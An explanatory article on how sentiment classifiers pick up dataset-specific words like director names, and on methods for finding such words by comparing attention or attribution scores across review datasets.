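# Comparing datasets to tell sentiment words from dataset-specific cues in text classifiers

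## Words that express sentiment and words that only accompany it

Sentiment classification sorts texts by the opinion they express. In its binary form, a program called a classifier labels each text, often a review, as positive or negative. Software first splits the texts into tokens, which are whole words in older systems and words or fragments of words in newer ones. A learning algorithm then adjusts the classifier until its answers fit the labels on a set of already labelled texts (the training data) as well as possible. Finally, the developer counts how often the classifier is right on labelled texts not used in training (the test data).

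A word can be associated with a sentiment label because it expresses that sentiment or only because it often appears in texts that do. "Terrible" appears in negative reviews because reviewers use it to condemn things. A director's name may appear mostly in positive reviews because critics happened to like his films. A learning algorithm is given only the texts and their labels, and a simple count of how often each word occurs with each label doesn't distinguish the two cases.

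### What a classifier learns from film reviews

Logistic regression, an old and transparent kind of classifier, makes this easy to see. In its simplest version it ignores word order and gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, above zero if the word counts towards the positive label and below zero if it counts towards the negative one. To classify a text, the model adds up the weights of the words in it, counting a word twice if it occurs twice, and turns the sum s into a probability that the text is positive:

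p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The classifier labels a text "positive" if p is above one half, which happens exactly when s is above zero. Training finds the weights that best fit the labelled texts.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted such a model to sentences from film reviews. The words with the largest positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". Those with the largest negative weights included "boring" and "failure", but also "seagal", after Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films. The weight of "seagal" was larger in magnitude than that of "failure", so the actor's name counted as stronger evidence of a bad review than a word that expresses a negative judgment.

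As an invented example, suppose "spielberg" has a weight of 1.5, "boring" has a weight of −1.2, and every other word has a weight of zero. The weights in a sentence calling Spielberg's latest film boring then sum to 0.3, which gives a probability of about 0.57, and the classifier wrongly labels the sentence positive.

Such cases are common. Wang and Culotta collected the 366 words in the film data whose weights had an absolute value above 1, which means a single occurrence changes the odds of a label by a factor of at least 2.7. Two annotators' judgements are recorded for 264 of these words, and they marked 90 as spurious. The share was higher in reviews of Kindle books, at 119 of 219. The annotators rarely disagreed (their raw agreement was around 96 percent), so people seem to find the distinction fairly natural, at least for words like these.

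### Why ordinary test data hides the problem

Developers usually train a classifier on one part of a collection and test it on another. If Spielberg's films did well in the training part, they did well in the test part too, so the weight on his name helps the classifier in both and test accuracy looks fine.

Wang and Culotta split their test sentences by whether a spurious word would help or mislead the classifier. The minority group contained negative sentences with "spielberg" and positive ones with "seagal", and the majority group contained sentences where the word and the label agreed. They then deleted suspected spurious words from the model step by step and measured the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive text above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). In the minority group, the AUC rose by up to 20 points on film reviews and up to 30 on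 Kindle reviews. In the majority group, it fell by about 20. Because the majority group was larger, overall performance slowly declined. A developer who looked only at overall performance would have concluded that the spurious words were worth keeping, which would have been correct for data from the same source.

A classifier that relies on words that only accompany sentiment stops being right when the source of the text changes. If it has learned to treat "Spielberg" as positive, one bad Spielberg film may be enough to mislead it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021; a different Wang from Culotta's co-author) tested a bigger change in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. Their classifier for Amazon reviews of kitchen goods was right on 98.2 percent of reviews of electronics, a closely related category, but on only 71.5 percent of film-review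 sentences. A weight on a brand of saucepan is no help with films, but spurious words don't explain the whole gap. Film critics also use many real sentiment words that rarely appear in kitchen reviews, and a model can't learn reliable weights for words that are rare in its training data.

The same fault can cause a different kind of harm outside sentiment classification. Classifiers for toxic comments may learn to associate the names of ethnic groups with toxicity, because those groups are often harassed, and then flag harmless comments that mention them.

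### Newer models have the same habit

Logistic regression is crude, but language models, which have already learned a good deal about English from large amounts of text, can also treat a name as a sign of sentiment. The problem arises during fine-tuning, when developers adapt a model to a task by training it further on labelled examples.

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute. In one experiment, a single irrelevant token accompanied one of two classes throughout the training data. They then tested the model on 25,000 texts from both classes, all containing that token. It assigned 24,686 of them to the class that the token had accompanied, while the model without this training assigned 14,003 to that class. The problem persisted with larger models and longer fine-tuning.

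This is an extreme case, since the token predicted the class perfectly in training. Natural words seldom predict a class that well. When Mateos Salles and colleagues checked ordinary film reviews, most tokens on their own were weak predictors of the label. Weaker correlations can still reduce accuracy when they change between datasets. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested BERT, a smaller language model from 2018 that many studies in this field use. When the word "honestly" became more common as star ratings rose, BERT predicted the ratings of Yelp reviews with 63 percent accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 36 percent on test reviews where the word became less common as ratings rose.

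A cue can also be spread across several tokens. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, fine-tuned six language models to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, using training data where gender and occupation went together 95 percent of the time. Names and pronouns revealed gender. When the link was reversed in the test data, the average AUC was 0.27 or 0.38, depending on the type of fine-tuning. Both are well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the models tended to rank the two occupations the wrong way round. After fine-tuning on balanced data, the average was about 0.94. Without fine-tuning, the same models reached 0.76, so most of the reliance on gender seems to have come from the labelled examples.

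Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report a contrary result in *UNMASK*, which is useful mainly as a warning about method. They searched two collections of film reviews for wording that strongly predicted the label, then had a language model rewrite reviews to remove that wording but keep the opinion. BERT's predictions barely changed, and none of the 13 features they could test mattered to those predictions. They had expected this because the features were largely sentiment words, and a review that loses one such word but keeps its opinion must express that opinion another way. The study covered only one model and one training run, and it is weak evidence that classifiers ignore names like "Spielberg". It does show that a word can correlate strongly with a label in the data without the model depending on that particular word, so counting words in a dataset is not enough to find out what a classifier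 relies on.

### Genuine and spurious words

Wang and Culotta call the link between a word and a label genuine if, other things being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in labelling the sentence. A spurious word, which many papers call a shortcut, correlates with the label in some dataset without helping to determine it. In practice, one tests a word by imagining it changed, with the rest of the text left alone, and judging whether the right label would change.

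"Spielberg" fails it at once. Put another director's name in a favourable review and the review is still favourable.

"Delicious" expresses sentiment, because replacing it with "bland" in a restaurant review changes the opinion. It is of little use for classifying film reviews, though, because film critics rarely need it. A word like this, which expresses sentiment but belongs mainly to one subject area, is called a domain-specific genuine word. Wang, Yang and colleagues give "ambitious" as an example from film reviews. Wang and Culotta found a less obvious example, "typo", which is a strong criticism in a Kindle book review but was missing from the general sentiment dictionary they had compiled. A classifier restricted to that dictionary's nearly 8,000 words did worse than one from which they had removed suspected spurious words, which is one reason not to rely on a dictionary to identify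 genuine words.

"Burgers" and "delicious" are both common in restaurant reviews and rare in film reviews, but only "delicious" expresses an opinion. Burgers can be good or bad, so mentioning them doesn't show what the reviewer thought. "Burgers" was among the words that Wang, Yang and colleagues' method picked out from Yelp reviews. Human annotators were asked whether the word determined the sentiment of sample sentences, and they confirmed that it was spurious.

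The word "not" is harder to classify. Removing it from "this film is not good" flips the verdict, so it clearly helps to determine the label. But a reader who knows only that a review contains "not" can infer very little about the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such words as necessary for the label but not sufficient, and contrast them with irrelevant ones such as the film title "Titanic". Their formal definition measures spuriousness by how far a word falls short of being sufficient, so "not" counts as highly spurious, though they add that even a human reader has to rely on it. They also concede that the definition may be too strict for language, where context can alter the effect of nearly any word. It seems better to call "not" genuine and to fault a classifier that predicts "negative" whenever the word appears. The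 simple logistic regression can hardly avoid this error, because it gives "not" one fixed weight and cannot detect that "not bad" is mild praise.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

Part of the difficulty with "not" is that researchers use "spurious" for two separate faults. In the older, statistical sense, a word is spurious if it is not a cause of the label. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes two variables that appear related, but whose relationship is "coincidental or confounded by an external variable". In the practical sense, a word is spurious if its link to the label does not hold in other data. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes this as the intuition that spurious features are "useful in the training data but unreliable in general".

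Papers often switch between the two meanings. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, began their survey with 65 papers and found very few that used a formal causal definition. Researchers tended to object to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not what a human would use, or did social harm.

The choice of meaning makes no difference for "Spielberg", since the name does not cause the label and its link to praise is not reliable elsewhere. But a correlation can have only one of these faults. Bell and Wang's example is the tidal range and the brightness of the night, which rise and fall together because the moon governs both. Neither causes the other, but the link is stable enough to predict the tides. Reviews could well contain similar links. If unhappy customers everywhere were more likely than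 happy ones to mention the manager, "manager" would predict complaints in every dataset without expressing an opinion.

A word can also affect the label and still be an unreliable cue. In natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, negation words often help create a contradiction. But *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that their correlation with contradiction appears in training data written by crowdworkers and not in text produced under more natural conditions. A classifier that relies on this correlation will fail on other text.

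The terms "genuine word" and "spurious word" refer to the first, causal meaning. This is the meaning that matters when asking whether a classifier responds to opinions, but it is hard to observe because a dataset records which words occurred with which labels but not the reason.

### The idea of comparing datasets

Cross-dataset comparison tries to identify words that express sentiment by measuring which words matter to a model across datasets. An analyst takes two datasets for the same task, such as film reviews and restaurant reviews, and gives every word an importance score on each, which is how much the model relies on that word, averaged over the dataset. The analyst then subtracts each word's score on the second dataset, the reference, from its score on the first, and ranks the words by the difference. Words that matter for films but hardly at all for restaurants come out on top. "Spielberg"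 should therefore rank high, and "terrible" should rank lower because it matters in both. Unlike Wang and Culotta's approach, which trains a second classifier on a few hundred words that people have already marked as genuine or spurious, this method needs no labels for individual words. But it can err in both directions. With restaurant reviews as the first dataset, "delicious" rises to the top along with "burgers", although it does express sentiment. And if "manager" were a shared artefact, meaning that it went with complaints in both datasets, its scores would largely cancel and the method would wrongly treat it as genuine.

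## How a word's importance to a model is scored

In logistic regression, a word's importance is its weight. BERT has no single weight for each word, and a word's effect depends on the words around it, so an analyst has to estimate importance by running the model on real texts. Wang and colleagues use BERT's attention weights for this because these are simple and fast to compute.

### Attention weights

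BERT represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, the new vector for a position depends largely on a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The weights, called attention weights, are never negative and add up to one. Each layer has several units, called heads, that compute such averages in parallel with different weights.

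BERT also places a special marker, called CLS (for "classification"), at the start of every text. After the last layer, a small classifier turns the vector at this marker into a probability for each label. Wang and colleagues therefore average the last layer's attention from the marker to each word over the heads. In the sentence "Spielberg is a good director", they expect "good" and "Spielberg" to get more attention than "is", "a" and "director".

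### From attention to a score

The calculation needs a fine-tuned model and a collection of texts. If BERT has split a word into fragments, Wang and colleagues first add up the attention on the fragments.

1. Multiply the attention a on each word by the probability of the label that the model predicts for the text, and add a minus sign if that label is negative. This gives ã = a × p(positive) or ã = −a × p(negative).
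2. For each word t in the vocabulary, average ã over all occurrences of the word. Call the result ā(t).
3. Divide by the sum of these averages over the whole vocabulary: I(t) = ā(t) / Σā.
4. Take the logarithm, log I(t).
5. Subtract a penalty for rare words. The final score is log I(t) − λ / log(1 + c), where c is the number of times the word occurs and λ is a constant that the analyst chooses.

Suppose "spielberg" occurs twice. In one review it gets attention of 0.25 and the model predicts "positive" with probability 0.9, so ã is 0.225. In the other it gets 0.10 and the model predicts "negative" with probability 0.8, so ã is −0.08. The average is 0.0725.

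A word's value takes its sign from the model's prediction for the whole text, so "boring" gets a positive value whenever it occurs in a review that the model labels positive. The values of a word like "the" mostly cancel because it occurs about equally often under both labels, while those of a word that occurs almost only in reviews labelled positive barely cancel. The score therefore combines how much attention a word gets with how unevenly it is spread over the predicted labels, and the second part is close to simple word counting. A word that gets moderate attention everywhere can score well just because it usually appears in favourable reviews, even if the model would make the same predictions without it.

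Step 3 doesn't change the ranking of the words, provided the total is positive. It divides every average by the same total, so after the logarithm all scores shift by the same amount. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm because some of the ratios are too small for a computer to handle reliably. The logarithm also turns ratios between averages into differences between scores. With natural logarithms, a word that scores one point higher than another, before the penalty, has an average about 2.7 times as large.

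### The penalty for rare words

Wang and colleagues added the penalty because some words that occurred only a few times got very high scores by chance. The table gives the penalty's size, assuming natural logarithms.

| Occurrences | λ = 4 | λ = 8 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

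At λ = 8, a word that occurs three times loses 5.8 points and a word that occurs 1,000 times loses 1.2. Because of this 4.6-point gap, the rare word needs an average about 100 times as large to get the same score. The factor is only about 10 at λ = 4 and about 320 at λ = 10. A large λ removes accidental high scores, but it also gives a low score to a director's name that occurs in three reviews, however strongly the model responds to it.

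Wang and colleagues compared the 50 top-ranked words for different values of λ to see how much the choice matters. The lists for 8 and 10 shared 46 words (an overlap of 0.92), while those for 4 and 10 shared 28 (0.56). They conclude that the method is not very sensitive to λ. That seems right for values between 8 and 10, but going from 4 to 10 replaces 22 of the 50 words, which is a substantial change. An analyst also can't tell from the overlap which list is better.

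### Two gaps in the published formulas

The paper gives the calculation both in the text and as pseudocode, but the two versions compute the average differently. The steps above follow the pseudocode, which averages over a word's own occurrences. The formula in the text adds up the same values but divides by mn, the number of texts times their length, which is roughly the number of tokens in the collection. Because that divisor is the same for every word, a word that occurs 1,000 times gets a value about 333 times as large as a word that occurs three times with the same attention. On the logarithmic scale, the more common word gains 5.8 points, which would more than cancel the penalty at λ = 8.

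The results fit the pseudocode better. The top words for SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences, include "impeccable", "exhilarating" and "refreshingly", which are not especially common even in film reviews. The list for Yelp reviews contains "is", which is hard to explain under either version. The penalty would also have little purpose if the formula already favoured common words, because rare words would then hardly ever get very high scores by chance.

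The second gap is that negative words can end up without a score. "Terrible" occurs mostly in texts that the model labels negative, so its average is below zero. If the total in step 3 is positive, the word's ratio is negative and has no real logarithm. (If the total is negative, positive words have no score instead.) This may be why the top words that Wang and colleagues list for SST-2 and Yelp are nearly all positive. Yelp's include "Awesome", "Excellent", "Great" and "Best", but not "worst" or "terrible".

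There is some evidence against this explanation. A diagram of the method in the same paper shows "bad" and "horrible" among the important words, and the spurious words that human judges later confirmed for SST-2 include "recycled" and "sitcom", which sound more like complaints than praise. Perhaps the program ignored the minus signs at some point, or ranked negative words separately. Both gaps are inferred from the published formulas, and the program behind the results may have worked differently. But anyone who implements the formulas literally will miss a whole class of spurious words. They could not find "seagal" or "New York Subway", the paper's own example of a phrase that a model wrongly associates with the negative label.

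### Coefficients and gradients as alternatives

Instead of attention, an analyst can start from the weights of a logistic regression, also called its coefficients. These can be read directly from the trained model, and their signs don't depend on the predicted label. However, words that always occur together, such as an actor's first name and surname, can split the weight between them arbitrarily. A coefficient also stays the same whichever texts the model is applied to, so comparing datasets requires training a separate model on each one. The coefficients describe only the logistic regression, and BERT may rely on different words.

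Integrated gradients is a method for networks like BERT. A gradient measures how much the output changes when one input number changes slightly. The gradient at the text itself can be misleading, because once a model is 99.9 percent sure of its answer, a slight change to even the most important word barely moves the probability. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a blank input, usually with every word vector set to zero, moves in a straight line to the real text, and adds up the gradients on the way. For an input number xᵢ with blank value x′ᵢ and a model output F, the attribution is

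(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 (the blank input) to 1 (the real text). Adding this up over the numbers in a word's vector gives the word's contribution. The contributions of all the words add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the blank input, so nothing goes missing. If F is the sum s in a logistic regression, each word's contribution is its weight times its count. For the earlier sentence about a boring Spielberg film, the method would give 1.5 for "spielberg" and −1.2 for "boring", which again add up to 0.3.

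Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, each of which needs its own gradient calculation. The model already computes attention weights when it makes a prediction, so using them takes much less computation on a large collection of texts.

Wang and colleagues ran their full method with attention scores and with integrated gradients, then asked human judges which of the top-ranked words were spurious. On SST-2, the judges confirmed 32 percent of the top 50 words as spurious with attention and 34 percent with integrated gradients. On Yelp, they confirmed 56 percent with attention and 60 percent with integrated gradients. Among the top 10 words, attention was ahead by one word on both datasets. These differences are too small to favour either score.

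The test can't show that either score is accurate, though, because the judges saw only sample sentences and had no information about how the model used the word. If a method ranked "burgers" near the top but the model ignored it, the judges would still have counted that as a success.

### The dispute over attention

Attention may not show what a model relies on, for two main reasons. First, by the last layer, the vector at each position also carries information from other words, so high attention on "film" may reflect the "dreadful" in front of it. Second, an attention weight measures only how much of a vector goes into the average. If the final classifier doesn't use what that vector contributes, the prediction doesn't depend on it, even if the weight is large.

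In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention often fails as an explanation, because different attention weights can lead to identical predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year that attention can still be informative under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues list the possible inaccuracy of attention-based methods among the limitations of their own work, citing Pruthi and colleagues, who found in 2020 that attention can be manipulated to deceive people who use it to check a model. Such manipulation proves that attention weights can differ from what a model relies on, but it is weaker evidence of how much they differ in a model that nobody has tampered with.

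One way to test importance scores is to hide the highest-scoring words and measure how much the model's confidence changes. A larger change means that the prediction depended more on those words, and researchers call such scores more faithful. *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (Firmawan and Darnoto, July 2026) compares SHAP with the same kind of attention that Wang and colleagues start from (last layer, averaged over heads). SHAP estimates a word's contribution by hiding many combinations of words and averaging the effects. When BERT classified film reviews, hiding the word with the highest SHAP score changed its confidence by 18.4 percent, compared with 11.3 percent for the word with the highest attention score. With five words hidden, the figures were 42.7 and 28.4 percent. Hiding the top SHAP words also changed confidence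 more in the three other models tested, and again on a collection of Twitter posts labelled for hate speech.

The comparison somewhat favors SHAP over attention, because SHAP scores words by hiding them and the test measures how well the scores predict the effect of hiding words. The study trained each model once and reports no figures for randomly chosen words, so it is hard to tell how much better than chance attention was. It is still reasonable to conclude that attention misses some of the words that matter most.

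Part of the problem may be the averaging over heads. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) inserted actors' names into film reviews as artificial spurious cues and traced how a large language model processed them. Some attention heads in the later layers attended to the names, and their activity changed the prediction. The paper's scoring method, which uses only the heads with a direct effect on the output, separated the inserted names from other words better than the existing methods it was compared with. Attention to a spurious name can therefore indicate that the model relies on it, at least in that model, but an average over all heads mixes the relevant ones with others that may have no effect on the answer.

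### Scores on unfamiliar text

Wang and colleagues apply the same model to both of the datasets they compare, so a classifier for film reviews also has to score the importance of words in restaurant reviews, which it never saw in training. If the scores are unreliable there, a word may look unimportant on the reference dataset simply because of measurement error.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested this directly. They fine-tuned BERT on one collection of reviews and, without further training, ran it on two others. They then used five attribution methods to pick out the most important words in each text and calculated two quantities from p, the model's probability for its original answer:

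- sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(top words only))
- comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without the top words))

Sufficiency is high if the top words alone support the same answer, and comprehensiveness is high if removing them makes the model much less confident. Chrysostomou and Aletras corrected both scores for the model's output on a blank input and averaged them over selections of 2, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words. As a check, they did the same with words ranked at random. Some of their sufficiency results are below. "Scaled attention" is attention multiplied by its gradient, which is how much the output would change if that attention weight changed.

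| Training data | Test data | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | Film sentences | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Film sentences | Yelp | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Yelp | Film sentences | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Amazon instruments | Amazon instruments | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Amazon instruments | Amazon pantry | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

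The second row is the most relevant, because Wang and colleagues also compared film sentences with Yelp reviews, using a model fine-tuned on the film sentences. On the Yelp reviews, attention beat random ranking by a larger margin than on the film sentences. Comprehensiveness was also higher for attention (0.28) than for random words (0.21). So for this pair of datasets, the scores on the reference dataset carry some information, but not much.

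Attention did worse on Amazon reviews. When a model trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.22, below the 0.27 for random words. Attention only matched random ranking on the instrument reviews too (0.26 for both), so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation. These models had three labels, and about 87 percent of the instrument reviews were positive, which may make it harder to single out decisive words. The failure may not carry over to Wang and colleagues' Amazon test, which used kitchen goods and electronics and had a different set-up. Still, it would be worth comparing attention with random words before trusting it on a new pair of datasets.

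Scaled attention did better than every other method on every pair. It is similar to the first step in Wang and colleagues' calculation, except that they multiply attention by the predicted probability rather than by the gradient. That probability is the same for every word in a text, so it can't distinguish a word that affected the answer from one that merely received attention. Using the gradient would be an obvious improvement to try, because it roughly captures this difference and takes little extra work to compute.

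Faithfulness rose on unfamiliar text in many cases, though Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected it to fall. They consider the rise misleading because the scores for random words often rose too. For the model fine-tuned on Yelp, random words had a sufficiency of 0.23 on Yelp and 0.41 on film sentences. A later study of the same dataset pairs, *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023), did find lower faithfulness on unfamiliar text, except for Yelp. Most attribution methods again beat random ranking on both familiar and unfamiliar text.

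Hiding words is an imperfect test. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, found that texts with many hidden words are very different from anything in the model's training data, so its predictions become erratic. In one example, a BERT classifier rated a phrase about "beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with about 99 percent confidence. Hiding the three most important words lowered this to 72 percent, but hiding two more raised it to 95. For 35 percent of the film sentences they tested, BERT's prediction never changed, however many words they hid. They conclude that such tests can compare attribution methods on one model but can't compare one model with another. This supports comparing scores within each row of the table above, where the model and texts stay the same, and being cautious about differences between rows.

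Even a perfectly faithful score would describe only the model that produced it. Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked the words of the same texts by attention in two models, one fine-tuned on that kind of text and one on another kind. The rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.68 when the models were fine-tuned on two different collections of film reviews, but 0.58 when one was fine-tuned on film sentences and the other on Yelp reviews. In one of their examples, which use scaled attention, a pantry review called a product delicious and well priced. The model fine-tuned on pantry reviews gave most weight to "delicious", while two models fine-tuned on reviews of music-related products gave more to "good" and "would recommend". In another, a film critic wrote of a "painfully funny ode to bad behavior", and the Yelp model gave most weight to "behavior", a word that Chrysostomou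 and Aletras consider more typical of restaurant reviews.

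## How the scores are compared across datasets

Once every word has a score on two datasets, comparing the scores takes only simple arithmetic. Interpreting a large difference is harder, because its meaning depends on which model produced the scores and whether the calculation used the second dataset's labels.

### Rescaling and subtracting

Wang and colleagues apply one model to two datasets, A and B. The scores may cover a wider range on one dataset than on the other, so they first rescale them. For a word t with score Î(t), the rescaled score is

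Ĩ(t) = (Î(t) − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest scores of any word on that dataset. The lowest-scoring word gets 0 and the highest-scoring word gets 1. They then calculate

D(t) = Ĩ_A(t) − Ĩ_B(t)

and rank the words by D. Those at the top are the suspected spurious words of dataset A. Subtracting the other way round gives the suspects for dataset B, which is the same list read from the bottom.

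As an invented example, suppose that scores run from −12 to −4 on restaurant reviews and from −14 to −5 on film reviews.

| Word | Restaurant score | Rescaled | Film score | Rescaled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | −4.4 | 0.95 | −5.6 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| burgers | −5.2 | 0.85 | −12.5 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| delicious | −4.8 | 0.90 | −12.0 | 0.22 | 0.68 |

"Burgers" scores 6.8 points above the minimum on the 8-point-long restaurant scale, so its rescaled score is 0.85. On the film scale, which is 9 points long, it scores 1.5 points above the minimum, which rescales to 0.17. The comparison separates "great" from the two food words but doesn't distinguish "burgers" from "delicious". Wang and colleagues add a synonym test to do that, replacing each suspect word with near-synonyms and checking whether the model's accuracy changes.

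A rescaled score is never below zero, so a word's difference can't be larger than its score on dataset A. Therefore, only words with high scores on A can reach the top of the list. Among the top 50 words after the comparison, those that human judges confirmed as spurious had an average rescaled score of 0.88 on Yelp and 0.95 on kitchen reviews.

Rescaling also removes anything that shifts all the scores on a dataset by the same amount. For example, Wang and colleagues divide every word's average by a total before taking the logarithm. A larger total lowers every score on that dataset equally, and subtracting the minimum cancels the shift.

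### Sensitivity to extreme scores and rare words

The scale for each dataset depends on just two words, which may be atypical. Suppose a word occurs twice in the film data with nearly the same attention, once in a review that the model labels positive and once in one that it labels negative. Its average is then close to zero, so the logarithm of that average is a large negative number. The table shows how the differences in the invented example would change if one word in the film data had an extreme score.

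| Word | Original difference | Lowest film score −23 | Highest film score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| burgers | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| delicious | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

Adding one very low or very high score to the film data does not affect the scores of the three words before rescaling. After rescaling, the very low score cuts the differences for the food words by more than half, and the very high score makes "great" look like a word that matters mainly in restaurant reviews. "Delicious" also overtakes "burgers" in both cases, because changing the film scale changes how much the film scores count against the restaurant scores.

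Comparing ranks would avoid most of this, since one extreme word can move any other word by at most one place. Wang and colleagues describe their idea as finding words with very different ranks on the two datasets, although their formula subtracts scores. But ranks treat a tiny gap between neighbouring words the same as a large one.

The penalty for rare words has a larger effect here than on a single dataset. With λ = 8, a word that occurs 1,000 times in restaurant reviews and three times in film reviews loses 4.6 points more on the film side, about half of the 9-point film scale in the example. A word can therefore rank high on the list of suspects mostly because it is rare in the reference dataset, even if it gets as much attention there when it occurs.

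If a word never occurs in the reference dataset, the published formulas leave its score undefined, because the penalty would require dividing by log 1, which is zero. An analyst has to decide how to handle such words, and the choice could change the list considerably. Setting their rescaled score to zero sends every important word that occurs only in dataset A to the top of the list. Leaving them out would discard many of the best candidates, such as the names of directors whom no restaurant reviewer mentions.

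### One model run on two datasets

Wang and colleagues compared two pairs of datasets. For the first pair, they trained BERT on the 67,349 training sentences of SST-2 and ran it on those same sentences and on Yelp test reviews. They reused the training sentences because SST-2's test set is small. For the second pair, they trained another BERT model on 80,000 Amazon reviews of kitchen goods and ran it on 10,000 other kitchen reviews and 10,000 electronics reviews.

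The second pair is the cleaner comparison. Both sets of reviews come from Amazon, so they probably differ mainly in subject matter, and the model had trained on neither set. SST-2 and Yelp differ in length and style as well as subject, and the model had already trained on the labeled SST-2 sentences. That alone probably made it more confident on them. Some of the differences between SST-2 and Yelp scores may therefore have nothing to do with whether a word genuinely conveys sentiment.

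In both cases, the score depends on the label that the model predicts, whether or not the prediction is right. The calculation never uses the labels of the reference dataset, so an analyst needs only one trained model and some unlabelled text of another kind.

It also makes the results for Yelp hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues list "burgers", "patio", "bartenders" and "staff" among the shortcuts extracted from Yelp. But according to their description, the Yelp scores came from the model trained on film sentences. That model was never trained on Yelp reviews, so it can't have learned from them that burgers go with praise. It may have given high attention to a conspicuous noun in reviews that it labelled positive for other reasons. Finding the shortcuts of a restaurant-review classifier would require training such a classifier and scoring its words.

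The formulas seem to imply that running one model on two datasets detects differences in vocabulary and context but does not directly test whether a word's correlation with the label recurs. Wang and colleagues do not state this conclusion. A word can score lower on the reference dataset for reasons that do not involve the correct labels: the word may be rare there, other words in the text may get more of the attention, or the surrounding text may lead the model to predict positive about as often as negative.

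Predicted labels can replace correct ones if the model is accurate on the reference dataset, as the kitchen model was on electronics reviews. But when a model relies on a spurious word, that word influences the predictions. Suppose a classifier has learned from restaurant reviews that "patio" goes with praise. An analyst runs it on hotel reviews, including 100 that mention a patio, half of them favourable. Assume that "patio" always gets attention of 0.1 and that the model always predicts its chosen label with probability 0.9, so each occurrence contributes 0.09 or −0.09.

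- If the model labels all 100 reviews correctly, the contributions cancel and the average is zero. "Patio" looks unimportant in hotel reviews, so the comparison flags it.
- If the model relies on "patio" so heavily that it labels 90 of the reviews positive, the average is 0.072. "Patio" now looks important in both datasets, and the comparison treats it as genuine.

The comparison can miss the words that the model relies on most when those words are common in both datasets. "Spielberg" is an easier case because the name rarely appears in restaurant reviews.

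### A separate model for each dataset

An analyst with labels for both datasets can train a classifier on each and compare their importance scores. In the "patio" example, the word occurs equally often in favourable and unfavourable hotel reviews, so the classifier trained on those reviews should not learn to treat it as positive. "Patio" should therefore score high in the restaurant model and low in the hotel model, and the comparison would flag it however heavily the restaurant model relies on it.

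Training a separate model on each dataset can also reveal smaller differences. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) mentions that "useful" expresses approval more often in reviews of kitchen appliances than in book reviews. A logistic regression trained on book reviews would probably give the word a smaller weight than one trained on kitchen appliance reviews.

Besides the need for extra labels, the main drawback of comparing datasets is noise. Two models can differ because their training data happened to contain different examples, or because training divided the weight differently between words that usually occur together. One way to estimate this noise is to split a single dataset in half at random, train a model on each half and subtract the scores. Any differences between those two models are due to chance, so a difference between film and restaurant models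 means little unless it is clearly larger.

### Word and label statistics without a model

It is also possible to compare datasets without training a classifier, by measuring how strongly each word is associated with the labels. A common measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing whether a text contains the word reduces the uncertainty about its label:

MI = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

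Here x indicates whether the word is present, y is the label, and the sum covers all four combinations. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, a word has a mutual information of about 0.03 bits if it occurs in 160 positive and 40 negative reviews, and zero if it occurs in 100 of each.

In *Simplified Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Miller (2019) used this measure to select the 100 words and two-word phrases most strongly associated with the labels of Amazon book reviews, and another 100 for electronics reviews. The two lists shared only 26 entries, including general sentiment terms such as "best", "bad" and "highly recommend". The entries selected only for books included "pages" and "writing", which name features of a book but express no opinion of it.

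But the electronics list also contained "poor", "not good" and "never buy", none of which reached the top 100 for books. Miller describes these as apparently general expressions that the selection missed. Book reviewers presumably use "poor" as a criticism too. When an analyst compares two lists with a fixed cut-off, a word that just misses one list looks the same as a word with no association. Subtracting scores avoids this problem because it measures the size of the difference.

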